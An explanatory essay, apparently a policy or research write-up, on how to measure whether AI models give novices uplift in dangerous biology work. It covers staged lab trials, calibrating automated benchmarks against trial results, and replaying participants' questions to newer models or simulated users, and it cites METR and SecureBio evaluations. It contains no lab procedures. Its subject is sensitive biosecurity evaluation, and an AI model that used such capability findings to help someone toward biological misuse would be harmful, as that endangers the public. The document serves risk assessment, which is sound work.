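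The best compromise is to start everyone at the beginning, measure each stage, and give anyone who fails a stage a working product so that they can attempt the next one. The team can then estimate, rather than assume, how success at one stage depends on success at another. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* similarly argues for several well-defined measures of success along a modular protocol. The overall completion rate should still count only people who passed every stage themselves.

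### Testing between trials

Even a good estimate for the whole chain applies only to the models that participants used. Because trials are too slow to repeat for every release, METR's February 2026 essay proposes using occasional large trials to validate automated tests. It also suggests that trials could eventually run continuously, with new participants joining as new models come out.

Automated tests can fit within a model's release schedule. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological filters off. It found that the model outscored every human expert on its tests of biological knowledge and also did well on tasks for AI agents, though the agent results were less conclusive. These scores don't measure how much the model would help a novice.

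Even if a company can still tighten a model's safeguards, METR thinks waiting for a trial to answer that question is tolerable only if misuse is unlikely and the next trial is not too far off. METR also notes that recent filters for dangerous requests probably took months to build, so it urges companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows a need for them and to think in advance about which results would trigger their use.

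### How to calibrate a test

To calibrate an automated test, researchers work out how well its scores predict the uplift that trials measure. They start by giving the same tasks to the model alone, to people without it and to people with it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* did this for several written tests and found that people using the models often scored lower than the models alone.

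That gap may change from one model to the next. On the Virology Capabilities Test, where novices with models scored 28 percent, the latest models alone scored 55 to 61 percent, according to the Hindustan Times. Novices with the latest models might score about 60 percent if they copied the answers, or not much above 28 percent if they used the models as poorly as before.

The next step is to plot the uplift each model gave in a trial against its test score and fit a curve. The points must come from different models, since results from different people using one model can't show how uplift changes as models improve. The Active Site trial gives only one point, because its participants could use several companies' models at once.

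A handful of trials cannot pin down the relationship between a model's score on an automated test and the uplift it gives people. Suppose four trials, each with about 75 people per arm, use models that score 30, 40, 50 and 60 percent on the test. Each trial's estimate of uplift has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. If a new model scores 75 percent, its predicted uplift has a margin of about ±18 points, even if the true relationship is a straight line. The relationship may not be straight, because a model might help little until it is reliable enough to get someone through a whole procedure and then help a great deal, and four trials would not show at what score that change happens.

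Between trials, people also become better at using AI, tasks and control conditions change, and test scores rise every year. Two quantities that both rise over time will look related even if neither affects the other. Many tests also reach their ceiling within months. The curve is then useless because a better model gets nearly the same score as its predecessor.

A better way to add points is to run several models in separate arms of one trial, with a shared control group. The team can include an older, weaker model to widen the range of scores. METR reports that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding arms costs less than running separate trials, although each new arm still needs participants.

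Researchers can also ask specialists to estimate the missing curve. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) asked specialists to estimate an attacker's chance of completing one step of a cyber attack, given a model's test performance. They had to assume that the attacker could use the model's capabilities, so their estimates leave out the chance that its safeguards would stop the attacker. Such estimates can serve as a starting point, but a curve built from them needs checking against trials as much as any other. The virologists who forecast the Active Site results expected several times as many people to finish as actually did.

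The team should check the curve against a trial that it did not use to fit the curve. Before the trial starts, it should publish the uplift it predicts from the model's test score, with an interval, and a simple baseline forecast, such as the same uplift as in the last trial. If the test-based prediction is no more accurate than the baseline over several trials, the test adds nothing to what people already knew. The interval must also be narrow enough to inform a decision, because a very wide one could contain every result and still be useless.

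### Replaying old questions

Much of the useful information in a trial is in the conversations. In SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, Jasper Götting ranks real-world uplift studies above automated tests as evidence, but sees an important place for both. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* quotes his proposal to connect them through "correlates of uplift". Researchers would find the points where a model helped participants or failed to help them, then match each to an automated task that measures the same ability. If one model helped people avoid a common mistake and another did not, the automated task should show the same difference.

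Replaying old conversations is a direct way to calibrate automated tests. Researchers give participants' original questions to a newer model, and specialists grade its answers without knowing which model wrote them. Rodriguez and colleagues examined a step in the cloning task that suits this method. They chose it because later success depended on it, they expected models to get it right when given enough context, and they could check participants' notebooks to see what they had done.

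The result of a replay can be used in the stage model. If the share of conversations with correct advice rises from 50 to 90 percent, and people follow correct advice as often as before, the success rate at that stage can rise by a factor of at most 1.8. The rise will be smaller if some people succeed despite bad advice.

Replaying old conversations with a newer model works best for a participant's first question. Later questions respond to the old model's answers, so the newer model would be continuing a conversation it would never have had. This can show whether the newer model corrects earlier errors, but not how the participant would have reacted to better advice from the start. Old conversations also contain few questions about the later stages, because few participants reached them. And someone with a current agent might hand over the whole problem instead of asking about it piece by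 piece.

A second language model could play the participant and respond to the new answers. Researchers can run thousands of these simulated users overnight at little cost, but they may write clearer questions than a beginner, notice mistakes a beginner would miss, and never get bored or give up. They also can't do physical work in a real laboratory or overlook something in front of them there. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients did better than real people, and their results varied less.

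Researchers should test simulated users on a finished trial before using them to predict a new one. In the cloning task, 27 of the 60 people in the treatment arm who requested materials used the wrong pieces of DNA. Simulated novices given the same 2025 models should make this mistake about as often, and for similar reasons. If nearly all of them choose correctly, they are too capable to stand in for the people in the trial.
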